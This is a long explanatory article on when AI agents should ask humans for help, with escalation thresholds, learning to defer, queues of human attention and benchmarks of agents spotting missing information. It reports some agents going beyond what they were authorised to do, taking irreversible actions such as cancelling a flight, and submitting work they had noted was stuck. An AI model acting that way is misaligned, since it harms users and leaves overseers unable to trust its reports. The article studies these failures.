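A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. A low threshold isn't a mistake in itself, because nobody had told the models in these runs how serious a wrong decision would be. But a team that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else would get far fewer questions.

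DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This measure is indirect, and some of the escalation curves used to derive it were erratic. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average estimated accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

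On a separate set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models escalated at least 68% of the time, with or without a hint. That is reasonable, since people disagree on these questions.

Next, two of the models were told that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, were given more room to reason before answering, or both. The table shows how often their choice to implement or escalate followed the 75% rule.

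| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because, although its predictions improved, it also asked a person for help less often. When it was also given a stated cost, it could use that cost in its reasoning.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. The model learned to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of a mistake, and escalate if the result was above 1. It then chose correctly every time in all but one test combination, where it chose correctly 98.3% of the time. It did just as well on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

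This near-perfect score mostly shows that the model could find a number and multiply it. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%, because it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because when a mistake is penalized 50 times as heavily as asking, almost any estimate leads to the correct decision to ask. When a mistake was penalized four times as heavily, so that the estimate mattered, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

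Teaching an agent the cost rule is much easier than giving it a good estimate of its chance of fixing a bug, which the rule requires. A team could estimate that chance from past results. If the agent correctly fixed 36 of 48 earlier export bugs, the estimate would be 75%. But a new bug may be harder than it looks, and the record is out of date once the model behind the agent changes. The model's own confidence may be no better a guide, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

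### Asking when help would change the result

An agent can also learn what to pass on while it learns the task. This approach, learning to defer, trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. Early work includes papers by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In a common form, training minimises

$$\sum_x \Big[(1-d(x))\,\ell_M(x) + d(x)\,\big(\ell_H(x) + c_l\big)\Big]$$

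where $d(x)$ is 1 if task $x$ goes to a person and 0 if the model keeps it, $\ell_M$ is the model's loss and $\ell_H$ the person's. The model's loss on a task counts only if the model keeps it, so training can sacrifice accuracy on tasks that people will do anyway. A designer can make this trade by hand, as on the refund grid, but learning to defer tries to find the division during training.

To train a model to decide when to ask a person, a team needs examples of people's work on the same kinds of task, and the resulting rule suits those particular people. If half of a support desk's staff leave, the model may keep sending their replacements questions that only the people who left answered well. Shaikh prefers to estimate the chance of success separately from the escalation rule, which lets a team recalculate its thresholds when costs change without retraining the model.

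Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, leave the agent as it is and add a layer that estimates whether help would improve its output. This estimate can differ from the agent's confidence, because an agent may be unsure about a question that nobody can answer better, or fairly sure about one where a quick check would expose an error. They aim to have the agent ask as rarely as possible while limiting the share of useful opportunities it misses. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold.

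The agent can find out whether help would have improved its output only by asking for it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have it ask for help on a small random share of the tasks it would otherwise do alone. If it asks on 5% of 400 such tasks, and help improves one of those 20, the team can estimate that help would have improved about 20 of the 400, though an estimate based on a single case is rough. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on diagnosis, database queries, household planning and maths, the model asked for help far less often with this method than without it, and missed a similar or smaller share of the cases where help would have improved its output. The drawback is that people sometimes have to answer questions that look unnecessary.

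### Asking partway through a task

A struggling agent can escalate before it finishes a task. At each step, it can hand the task over or continue and learn more about its chances of success. Choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act is an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh applies this idea to a small model that hands its work to a stronger model, not to a person.

The small model keeps an estimate $B_t$ of its chance of success and updates it from signals such as how uncertain it is about its next word. Let $q$ be the chance that the stronger model is right, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $\kappa$ the cost of each further step. If the model had to choose at step $t$ between escalating and finishing all $T$ steps alone, it should escalate when

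$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

At the last step this becomes $q - \gamma/L$, which has the same form as $h - c_l/c_w$. Before then, the model can also take another step and decide later. In Shaikh's simulation, further steps were informative and had a low cost, so the best policy escalated before the last step only if the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold of between 2% and 8%. At the last step, the threshold rose to 75%. A policy that ignored the value of waiting started with a threshold of 83%, while the average task had a 60% chance of success, so it escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. It was less accurate than the best policy (93.4% against 96.0%) and had a higher cost.

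Shaikh also tried a simpler version with one fixed threshold on 257 short Python tasks. Reaching 75% accuracy took about 30% less computation than letting the small model finish before deciding. This result comes from a single run with one pair of models. At first, the small model's estimate was barely better than chance, ranking a success above a failure 51% of the time, but this rose to 76% by the end.

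Interrupting a developer is usually much more disruptive than calling a larger model, which favours waiting. A developer can also answer one question and leave the rest to the agent, whereas in Shaikh's model escalation ends the smaller model's part. But an agent that waits to ask for a missing fact may have to redo whatever it built on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that used a range of software tools. Goal information specifies what the agent should produce, and input information specifies which data it should use.

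| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the work | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. This slightly overstates the drop, since goal information supplied at 30% still brought a quarter of the possible gain. Input information brought a smaller gain that lasted until about halfway, and supplying it at 90% made results worse than never supplying it. In code repair, however, a missing rule supplied at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%. The samples were small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information in the table.

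Whether to keep the apostrophe is goal information, so the agent should ask before it writes the fix. Models that could choose when to ask often asked later than that or not at all. In 300 sessions with incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through. Asking in 52% of sessions isn't obviously too often, since every task lacked something, though the gap was sometimes harmless. Gulati and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much.

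### Whether agents notice what is missing

Asking early only works if the agent has found the gap in its task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. For instance, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", without defining quick.

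Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models when it had to ask. With all the information, it solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts, but only 39.3% when it had to find the gaps itself. On the coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, which helps explain the size of the drop. Opus resolved about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent would resolve all the gaps in a four-gap task about 14% of the time, assuming it resolves each one independently.

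Trinh and colleagues also scored how many of an agent's questions were relevant, so that an agent couldn't do well by asking about everything. Opus's questions on database tasks were relevant 54% of the time. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Opus sometimes did, but in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

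Opus found 11% of the gaps when it could read only the task description, compared with 61% when it could also inspect the database. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions before it starts. But Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that it should ask about the goal before it has done much work. Reading the code and data before changing anything would let it find gaps and still ask early, at least when the gaps are visible by then.

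Training can help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell when to stop. It used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. Models did better when a tool was missing or broken (61% on average) than when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting (40%), so they seem to notice a lack of ability more easily than a lack of information. Because agents could refuse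 instead of asking, the scores don't show whether they would have asked anything useful.

Models that were better at a task were no better at knowing when not to do it. Models were also no more careful when their actions would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. On the tasks where they should have stopped, they declined or asked 63.0% of the time if the task involved such actions and 62.0% if it only called for a report. An agent following the threshold rule would be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. In some runs, agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

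Newer models still have trouble working out which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. With every fact supplied, between 5% and 28% of the models' first plans were unworkable. When the models had to ask a simulated operator for some of the facts, between 58% and 98% of first plans were unworkable.

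To measure whether a fact is worth asking about, Tang, Fan and colleagues calculate its regret:

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\ \ell_1(x)\}$$

Here $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ if the fact doesn't hold, and $\ell_1(x)$ is the loss if it does. The regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe unchanged. The price of maltose did change the best recipe, so that was the price to ask about.

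Many of the facts that affected the best plan had lookalikes, which were similar facts with no effect on it. In one task, vehicle 1's return by 10:00 affected the best plan, but vehicle 2's return by 10:40 did not. Before their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that mattered and between 32% and 41% of the lookalikes. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but uncovered only 37% of the facts that mattered.

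The simulated operator answered only questions about specific things, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher would probably have answered that question. But when 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tests that rely on such simulations may therefore overstate how much an agent learns when a person rejects its work.

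Sometimes an answer also helps with later tasks. If the developer says that exports should always keep a customer's punctuation, the agent can apply this to later bugs. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reports a test of eight agents with simulated users who had standing rules of this kind. Giving the agents the rules raised their accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points, but the agents seldom asked for the rules, even when the researchers prompted or forced them to ask questions. Under the threshold formula, if the same answer settles $n$ tasks and the agent would otherwise make the same guess on all of them, it should guess only when $p \ge 1 - c_l/(n c_w)$. With ten tasks and a mistake four times as bad as asking, the threshold rises from 75% to 97.5%.

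### Staying within its authority

An agent can have the ability and information it needs for a task and still do something it has no permission to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested whether four models stayed within what the person had authorised, using 286 tasks based on real incidents. The models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning didn't consistently change this. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in it. Asking the person before finishing could help.

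Agents can often finish a job without exceeding their authorisation. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting unauthorised shortcut and a permitted way to succeed. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without doing anything unauthorised.

Software can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's judgement. Copilot can't merge its fix for the apostrophe bug, for example. But permissions are often broader than the task. An agent that needs write access to correct one customer's name may be able to change every name in the database, so it still has to recognise that the developer asked for only one.

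## How many tasks share one person's attention

The threshold rule for when an agent should ask assigns a fixed value to a person's time. That is reasonable for a developer with one agent, who can usually answer its question straight away. With ten agents, a question may sit behind several others, and the rest wait while she answers each one, so the value of her time depends on how busy she is.

### How waiting grows

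Suppose a developer takes six minutes on average to answer a question, so she can answer ten an hour. The simplest model of her situation is the M/M/1 queue, in which questions arrive at random, one person answers them one at a time, and the answering times vary widely around their average. If $\lambda$ questions arrive per hour and she can answer $\mu$, the mean time between asking and having the answer, in hours, is

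$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Questions per hour | Share of her time spent answering | Mean time to an answer | Questions open on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

Going from eight questions an hour to nine doubles the time it takes to get an answer, although the developer still has a tenth of her time free. The ninth question adds five hours of waiting, one hour for its own answer and half an hour for each of the other eight, so most of the extra delay falls on agents that didn't ask it.

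In real queues, questions wait less than this if they arrive at regular intervals and take equally long to answer, but much longer if the developer spends the morning in meetings.

### A threshold that counts the wait

Let $c_l$ again be the cost of asking, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action, and $p$ the agent's chance of being right. If each hour of delay costs $c_d$, and the person's answers are right, the agent should act when

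$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c_l + c_d W}{c_w}$$

Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1, an error as a loss of 4, and each hour of delay as a loss of 2. With no wait, an agent should ask when it is less than 75% confident. At eight questions an hour, the half-hour wait adds 1 to the loss from asking, so the threshold falls to 50%. At nine questions an hour, the wait is an hour and the threshold falls to 25%.

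An agent that kept the 75% threshold during a busy hour would ask even with a 60% chance of being right. It would pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.6, and its question would lengthen the queue for the next agent. Some companies already adjust for this. OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can change the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short, according to Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*

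The adjusted threshold still includes only the agent's own wait. Suppose every question concerns a vague complaint that the agent would get right half the time, so an answer prevents an expected loss of 2. Agents that each follow the formula will keep asking until the wait adds a loss of 1, which happens at eight questions an hour. Each question then causes a total loss of 2, which cancels the benefit of the answer. The developer spends 80% of her hour answering, and the team is no better off than if nobody had asked.

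With $\lambda$ questions an hour, the team's hourly gain from asking is

$$\lambda\left(2 - 1 - \frac{2}{10 - \lambda}\right)$$

The gain is largest, about 3, at about 5.5 questions an hour. Agents that share a person should therefore ask less often than each would choose to on its own.

### Thresholds that follow the queue

An average rate of questions hides how much the queue changes from one moment to the next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a threshold that depends on how many questions are waiting right now. In their model, a language model answers each query or passes it to a queue of experts, who are always right. Each answer comes with a confidence level, such as how many of several attempts agreed. The best policy sends a query to the experts if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

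$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

Here $b$ is the number of queries waiting, $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $M(b)$ is the cost of adding one more query to the queue. $M(b)$ includes the expert's time and the expected increase in all later costs, such as delays to other people's queries.

The last query of the day is the simplest case because no queries arrive after it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for using the expert's time, 4 for an error, and 0.1 per round for each waiting query, and the experts clear one query in half of the rounds. Then $M(b) = 1 + 0.1(2b + 1)$. The threshold is 72.5% with an empty queue, 47.5% with five queries waiting, and 22.5% with ten. With 15 or more, the model should answer the query itself, however unsure it is. Earlier in the day, $M(b)$ must also include the delay to later queries.

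The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system can learn it only from queries that experts answer. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring those queries and the error is never corrected. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it would treat a confidence level with 10 right answers out of 10 as 41% accurate, and one with 100 out of 100 as 92% accurate. The system therefore sends experts many queries at unfamiliar confidence levels early on, but fewer when the queue is long.

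Saketos and colleagues tested this on maths and medical questions with Qwen models. In the medical test, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts could clear each query before the next arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. A support desk whose staff answer almost at once could therefore keep a fixed threshold.

### Choosing posts for review

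Moderation queues are much more crowded. According to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for the spring of 2023. That is about four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically estimate how harmful each post is and set two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people.

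Lykouris and Weng find two faults with fixed thresholds. The thresholds ignore changes in the number of posts and reviewers, so the queue overflows at some times and leaves reviewers with too little to do at others. They also use only a post's average expected harm, and a borderline average doesn't mean a mistake would matter much.

Suppose type X posts are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per day. Their average effect is zero, on the border between keeping and removing them, and keeping them all allows an average of 0.5 units of harm per post per day. Type Y posts have a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good per day and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. They are clearly beneficial on average, so a fixed threshold might keep them without review. But keeping them all allows an average of 2 units of harm per post per day, four times as much as for type X.

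Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID (short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), sends a post to reviewers when the loss that a review could avoid exceeds the congestion it would cause. The avoidable loss is the daily loss from the better of the two automatic decisions, keeping or removing, multiplied by the number of days for which the post matters. BACID estimates congestion by counting the posts of the same type already waiting:

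$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k > Q_k$$

For type $k$, $r_k$ is the daily loss, $\ell_k$ is the number of days a post matters, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts waiting. $\beta$ sets how heavily avoidable losses weigh against congestion. If posts matter for four days and $\beta = 1$, the left side is 2 for type X and 8 for type Y. BACID then admits a type X post only if fewer than two type X posts are waiting, and a type Y post only if fewer than eight type Y posts are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID gives her a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

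Lykouris and Weng measure each policy's average loss against a benchmark with the same limited review capacity. If software decides everything or people review everything, the excess loss can grow in proportion to the longest time a post matters. Under BACID, the excess loss is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the square root of that time. In simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

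When the harm of each type of post is still uncertain, a review also provides data for classifying later posts. Lykouris and Weng's learning version keeps a separate place for a post chosen for learning, holds only one there at a time, and gives it priority for review. This limit keeps training examples from using up the reviewers' time.

BACID and KL-PBD both assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer, even at the end of a long queue. Reviews by tired or rushed people would be less valuable, which is another reason to send fewer posts when the queue is long.

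### Searching or working instead of waiting

If an agent on an issue tracker doesn't know whether an export should keep a customer's apostrophe, it can act anyway, ask a person, search old issues for the answer, or work on something that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a test for an empty spreadsheet. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents with these options and one person who can answer their questions.

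Each agent in Wang, Liu and Wang's model has one task with one missing piece of information. The task may also contain independent work, which can be done without that information. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of work, and it can have a question waiting for the person at the same time. The person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the person gets to the question, the agent withdraws the question.

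A failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. Let $p$ now be the chance that it is there, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if so. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, about 4% after four, and about 2% after five.

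Suppose the agent has finished its other work and its question is already waiting. Each period of delay costs $w$, a search costs $c$, and the person's time to answer costs $\eta$. When the person is unavailable, the agent should search again if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

The expected wait for the person is $1/a$ periods, so the bracket is the amount a successful search saves. In the paper's example, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, so the bracket equals 3. After four failures, another search saves 0.13 on average and is worth making. After five, it saves only 0.07, so the agent should stop and wait.

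When the agent should ask depends on $\kappa$, the cost of interrupting the person. In the example, it should ask immediately if $\kappa$ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if $\kappa$ is 3, and after three failed searches if $\kappa$ is 8.

### Why other work can mean asking sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to interrupt anybody. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that it can have more. In their example, one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, and an interruption costs 1. The other costs are as before. Working through the possible outcomes gives these expected costs:

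| | Search first, then ask if necessary | Ask first, and search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching first, since it would otherwise be idle. Once it has other work, searching delays that work, but the agent can continue it while waiting for an answer. The best choice therefore changes from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

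For the task with other work, being able to withdraw a question lowers the best achievable cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person answers more often. If the agent could no longer search after asking, the cost of asking first would be 4.00, and the agent should search first. A team that judged its agents by how few questions they ask would therefore prefer the arrangement with the higher cost.

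The effect extends beyond this narrow example. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang, Liu and Wang examined. Withdrawal lowered the cost in all of them and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40%. The effect is also consistent with Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about the goal loses most of its value early on. However, an agent that works while it waits must be able to tell which parts of the work don't depend on the answer, and the model assumes that it can.

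### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, a simple system would give each one a score, perhaps based on urgency, and show the person the highest. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed from one task at a time can always pick the best question. Their counterexample has three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
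|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available and answers one question per period. The agents have no other work, and searching and asking both take very little effort.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order, even though A and B haven't changed. The expected total cost is now 7.65 if the person answers A first and 7.36 if they answer B first.

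If the person starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both need her in the second period. If she starts with B, A's agent has a 75% chance of finding its own answer in the meantime, which would leave her free for C. With only A and B, no third task could use that free period, so the urgent task, A, came first. Any score that ranks A above B when there are two tasks must also do so when there are three, where that order is wrong.

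Finding the best plan for a whole group of tasks quickly becomes impractical, since the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang therefore work with pairs. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it has a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they share one. The pairwise price of shared attention is the difference:

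$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

If neither task has any work left and only the person can supply the answers, the more urgent one goes first. The other waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average, so the price is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{\min(w_i, w_j)}{a}$$

Suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The second task then waits two more periods at a cost of 1 each, so the price is 2.

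The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by adding the cost of each task on its own and an extra cost for each pair. Suppose a third task, also with a delay cost of 1 per period, joins the first two. On their own, the tasks would cost 8, 2 and 2, and each of the three pairs adds 2, for a total of 18. This estimate is exact, because the tasks wait two, four and six periods on average and cost 8, 4 and 6. For more complicated groups, the sum is only an approximation. In each period, PCP picks the combination of searches, work, questions and answers with the lowest total of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

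### How well the policy performed

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, PCP's expected cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. PCP's cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question without searching, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. It was 29% lower than that of a third rule, under which each agent works until it is stuck, searches once and then asks.

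These rules are easy to beat, since two of them never search and the third always searches before asking. A stronger baseline chooses sensibly between searching and asking for each task but ignores how tasks delay one another. PCP saved only 1.1% on average against that baseline, and up to 17.4% in individual cases. With few tasks, therefore, most of the benefit comes from letting agents search, and accounting for how tasks delay one another adds little. In a separate set of simulations, the saving from accounting for these delays rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

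Wang, Liu and Wang also tried the policies with agents that ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit, but the instructions left out the limit. To find it, the agent could ask a scripted person or search a packet of documents, some of which were out of date or about other purchases. The agents always chose the right supplier and always recognised whether a packet contained the limit, so the costs differed only because of coordination.

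PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and searching had a high cost. It helped most when the person was available a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, with an average cost 11% lower than that of the policy that ignored shared delays. Under that policy, every agent waited for the person because no search was worthwhile for a single agent. PCP had some agents search anyway, because each successful search left the person free to help another agent. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the saving varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 27%. The model predicts an average saving of 9.4% for this setting, which supports the result more strongly than the ten groups do.

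The model optimistically assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. A rule in an old issue may be out of date, and the agents in HiL-Bench often failed to notice a gap. PCP also needs the probabilities that the records hold the answer, that a search finds it and that the person is available. When Wang, Liu and Wang gave it wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but one case was 10.3% above it. When the value for the person's availability was too low, PCP did worse than the policy that ignored shared delays.

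The threshold rule covers when an agent should guess instead of asking, but agents in the model can't guess. A working system would need both the rule and the model, and nobody has yet shown how to add the rule to the model. The person in the model also answers one question at a time and becomes available at random. A real developer is more likely to sit down at two o'clock and answer six questions in a row, so it would be important to have questions ready by then. In the model, each interruption is also equally disruptive, however many unrelated tasks the person has to switch between.

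### People who supervise several agents

The M/M/1 queue assumes questions keep arriving however many are already open. But if each agent stops after asking, a developer with five agents never has more than five questions open, so the calculation changes. Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes on average between questions, and she again takes six minutes to answer.

| Agents | Mean time to an answer | Agents working at any moment, on average |
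|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 3.6 |
| 10 | 31 minutes | 4.9 |
| 20 | 90 minutes | 5.0 |

If a person can answer at most ten questions an hour and each answer gives an agent half an hour of work, no more than five agents can be working on average, however many the person starts. Starting ten agents instead of five adds about one working agent, and starting 20 instead of ten adds almost none. If each answer gave an agent an hour of work, the limit would be ten.

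Most people don't yet run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found from usage data that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's own staff ran more. Only 10.7% of them kept to one workflow at a time and 28.6% regularly oversaw five or more agents, according to a summary of the study on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog (2026). The summary also reports that agents worked 71 or more hours in a day for the top 1% of staff, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop.

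Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI isn't typical, since its staff know the models well and face no usage limits. The Next Web points out that every figure comes from a company that profits from Codex. The study counts how many agents ran at once, not how many a person could supervise well. Virtualization Review (2026) also notes that the study doesn't directly show gains in productivity or quality.

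In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, agents working directly with employees at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even outside technical jobs, reading everything the agents wrote would take half an employee's week.

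Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to reports on the study in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. (In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives 80% as the share of session delays that come from waiting for people, which would mean less waiting overall.)

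Even if agents spend 80% of their time waiting, employees don't necessarily have too many agents. In the example with 30 minutes of work between questions, agents would wait that much if one developer had 25 of them. But a single agent would wait just as much if she took two hours to notice its question. Diario TI says the agents were waiting for new instructions, so the figure may also include time after they had finished their tasks.

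It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses little computing power, so its idle time costs little. The delay matters only if somebody needs the result, which is why Wang, Liu and Wang attach the penalty for waiting to the task. By that measure, an agent that waits all night with a fix nobody needs until Friday does the team almost no harm.

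Employees have responded by building tools to monitor and sort their agents' requests. These tools can save attention, but someone has to build and watch them. Wilmers and colleagues call the work of setting up and supervising agents "meta-work", and Business Today reports that it grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic is no more typical than OpenAI. Diario TI also notes that Anthropic's figure for human hours assumes a 40-hour week, so the ratio of six to one compares agents' running time with a standard working week. It doesn't mean that the agents did six times as much useful work.

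None of these figures measures how divided attention affects the person's own performance. *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI* (Chen, Yang and Fu, 2026) measured this effect in customer service, using chats from May to July 2024 at a Chinese smart-home company whose staff handled customers together with an AI system. Each one-unit increase in multitasking added 1.7 seconds to the response time and lowered a measure of customers' emotion by about 1.14%. Anecdotally, some heavy users told Axios that supervising several fast-moving agents left them mentally exhausted (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026).

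Simply comparing busy and less busy staff could mislead, for example because the best workers may get the most chats. Chen and colleagues therefore used sudden changes in how many chats a worker's colleagues completed, which presumably change her load for reasons unrelated to her skill. The effects per unit of load are small, and answering customers differs from supervising coding agents that run for half an hour.

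Chen and colleagues also found that multitasking made staff worse at dividing the work between themselves and the AI, which slowed their responses and worsened customers' emotion. The queueing models leave out this effect. A developer with too many agents may answer late, and she may also give the next agent a bug she should have kept and get more questions back as a result.

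## How work changes hands before it is finished

A developer with several agents may not get back to the apostrophe bug until Copilot's session has run out. She, a colleague or a new session of the agent then has to continue the half-finished fix. Work also changes hands in a takeover, or when an agent escalates a whole task.

### What the next worker needs

Suppose Copilot spent its 59 minutes finding the fault, trying two fixes that didn't work and starting on a third. Meanwhile, the developer decided that the export should keep the apostrophe. Whoever continues needs to know five things:

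| | In the apostrophe bug | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The export has to keep the apostrophe | The next worker removes it, and a reviewer rejects the fix |
| The present state | The third fix works on Mac but not yet on Windows | The next worker starts again, or assumes the fix is finished |
| What the last worker tried | Two other fixes produced files that wouldn't open | The next worker tries them again |
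| What remains open | Whether customers need new copies of their old exports | The issue closes and nobody asks |
| Who may now decide | The support lead decides about old exports | The next worker waits for the wrong person, or decides alone |

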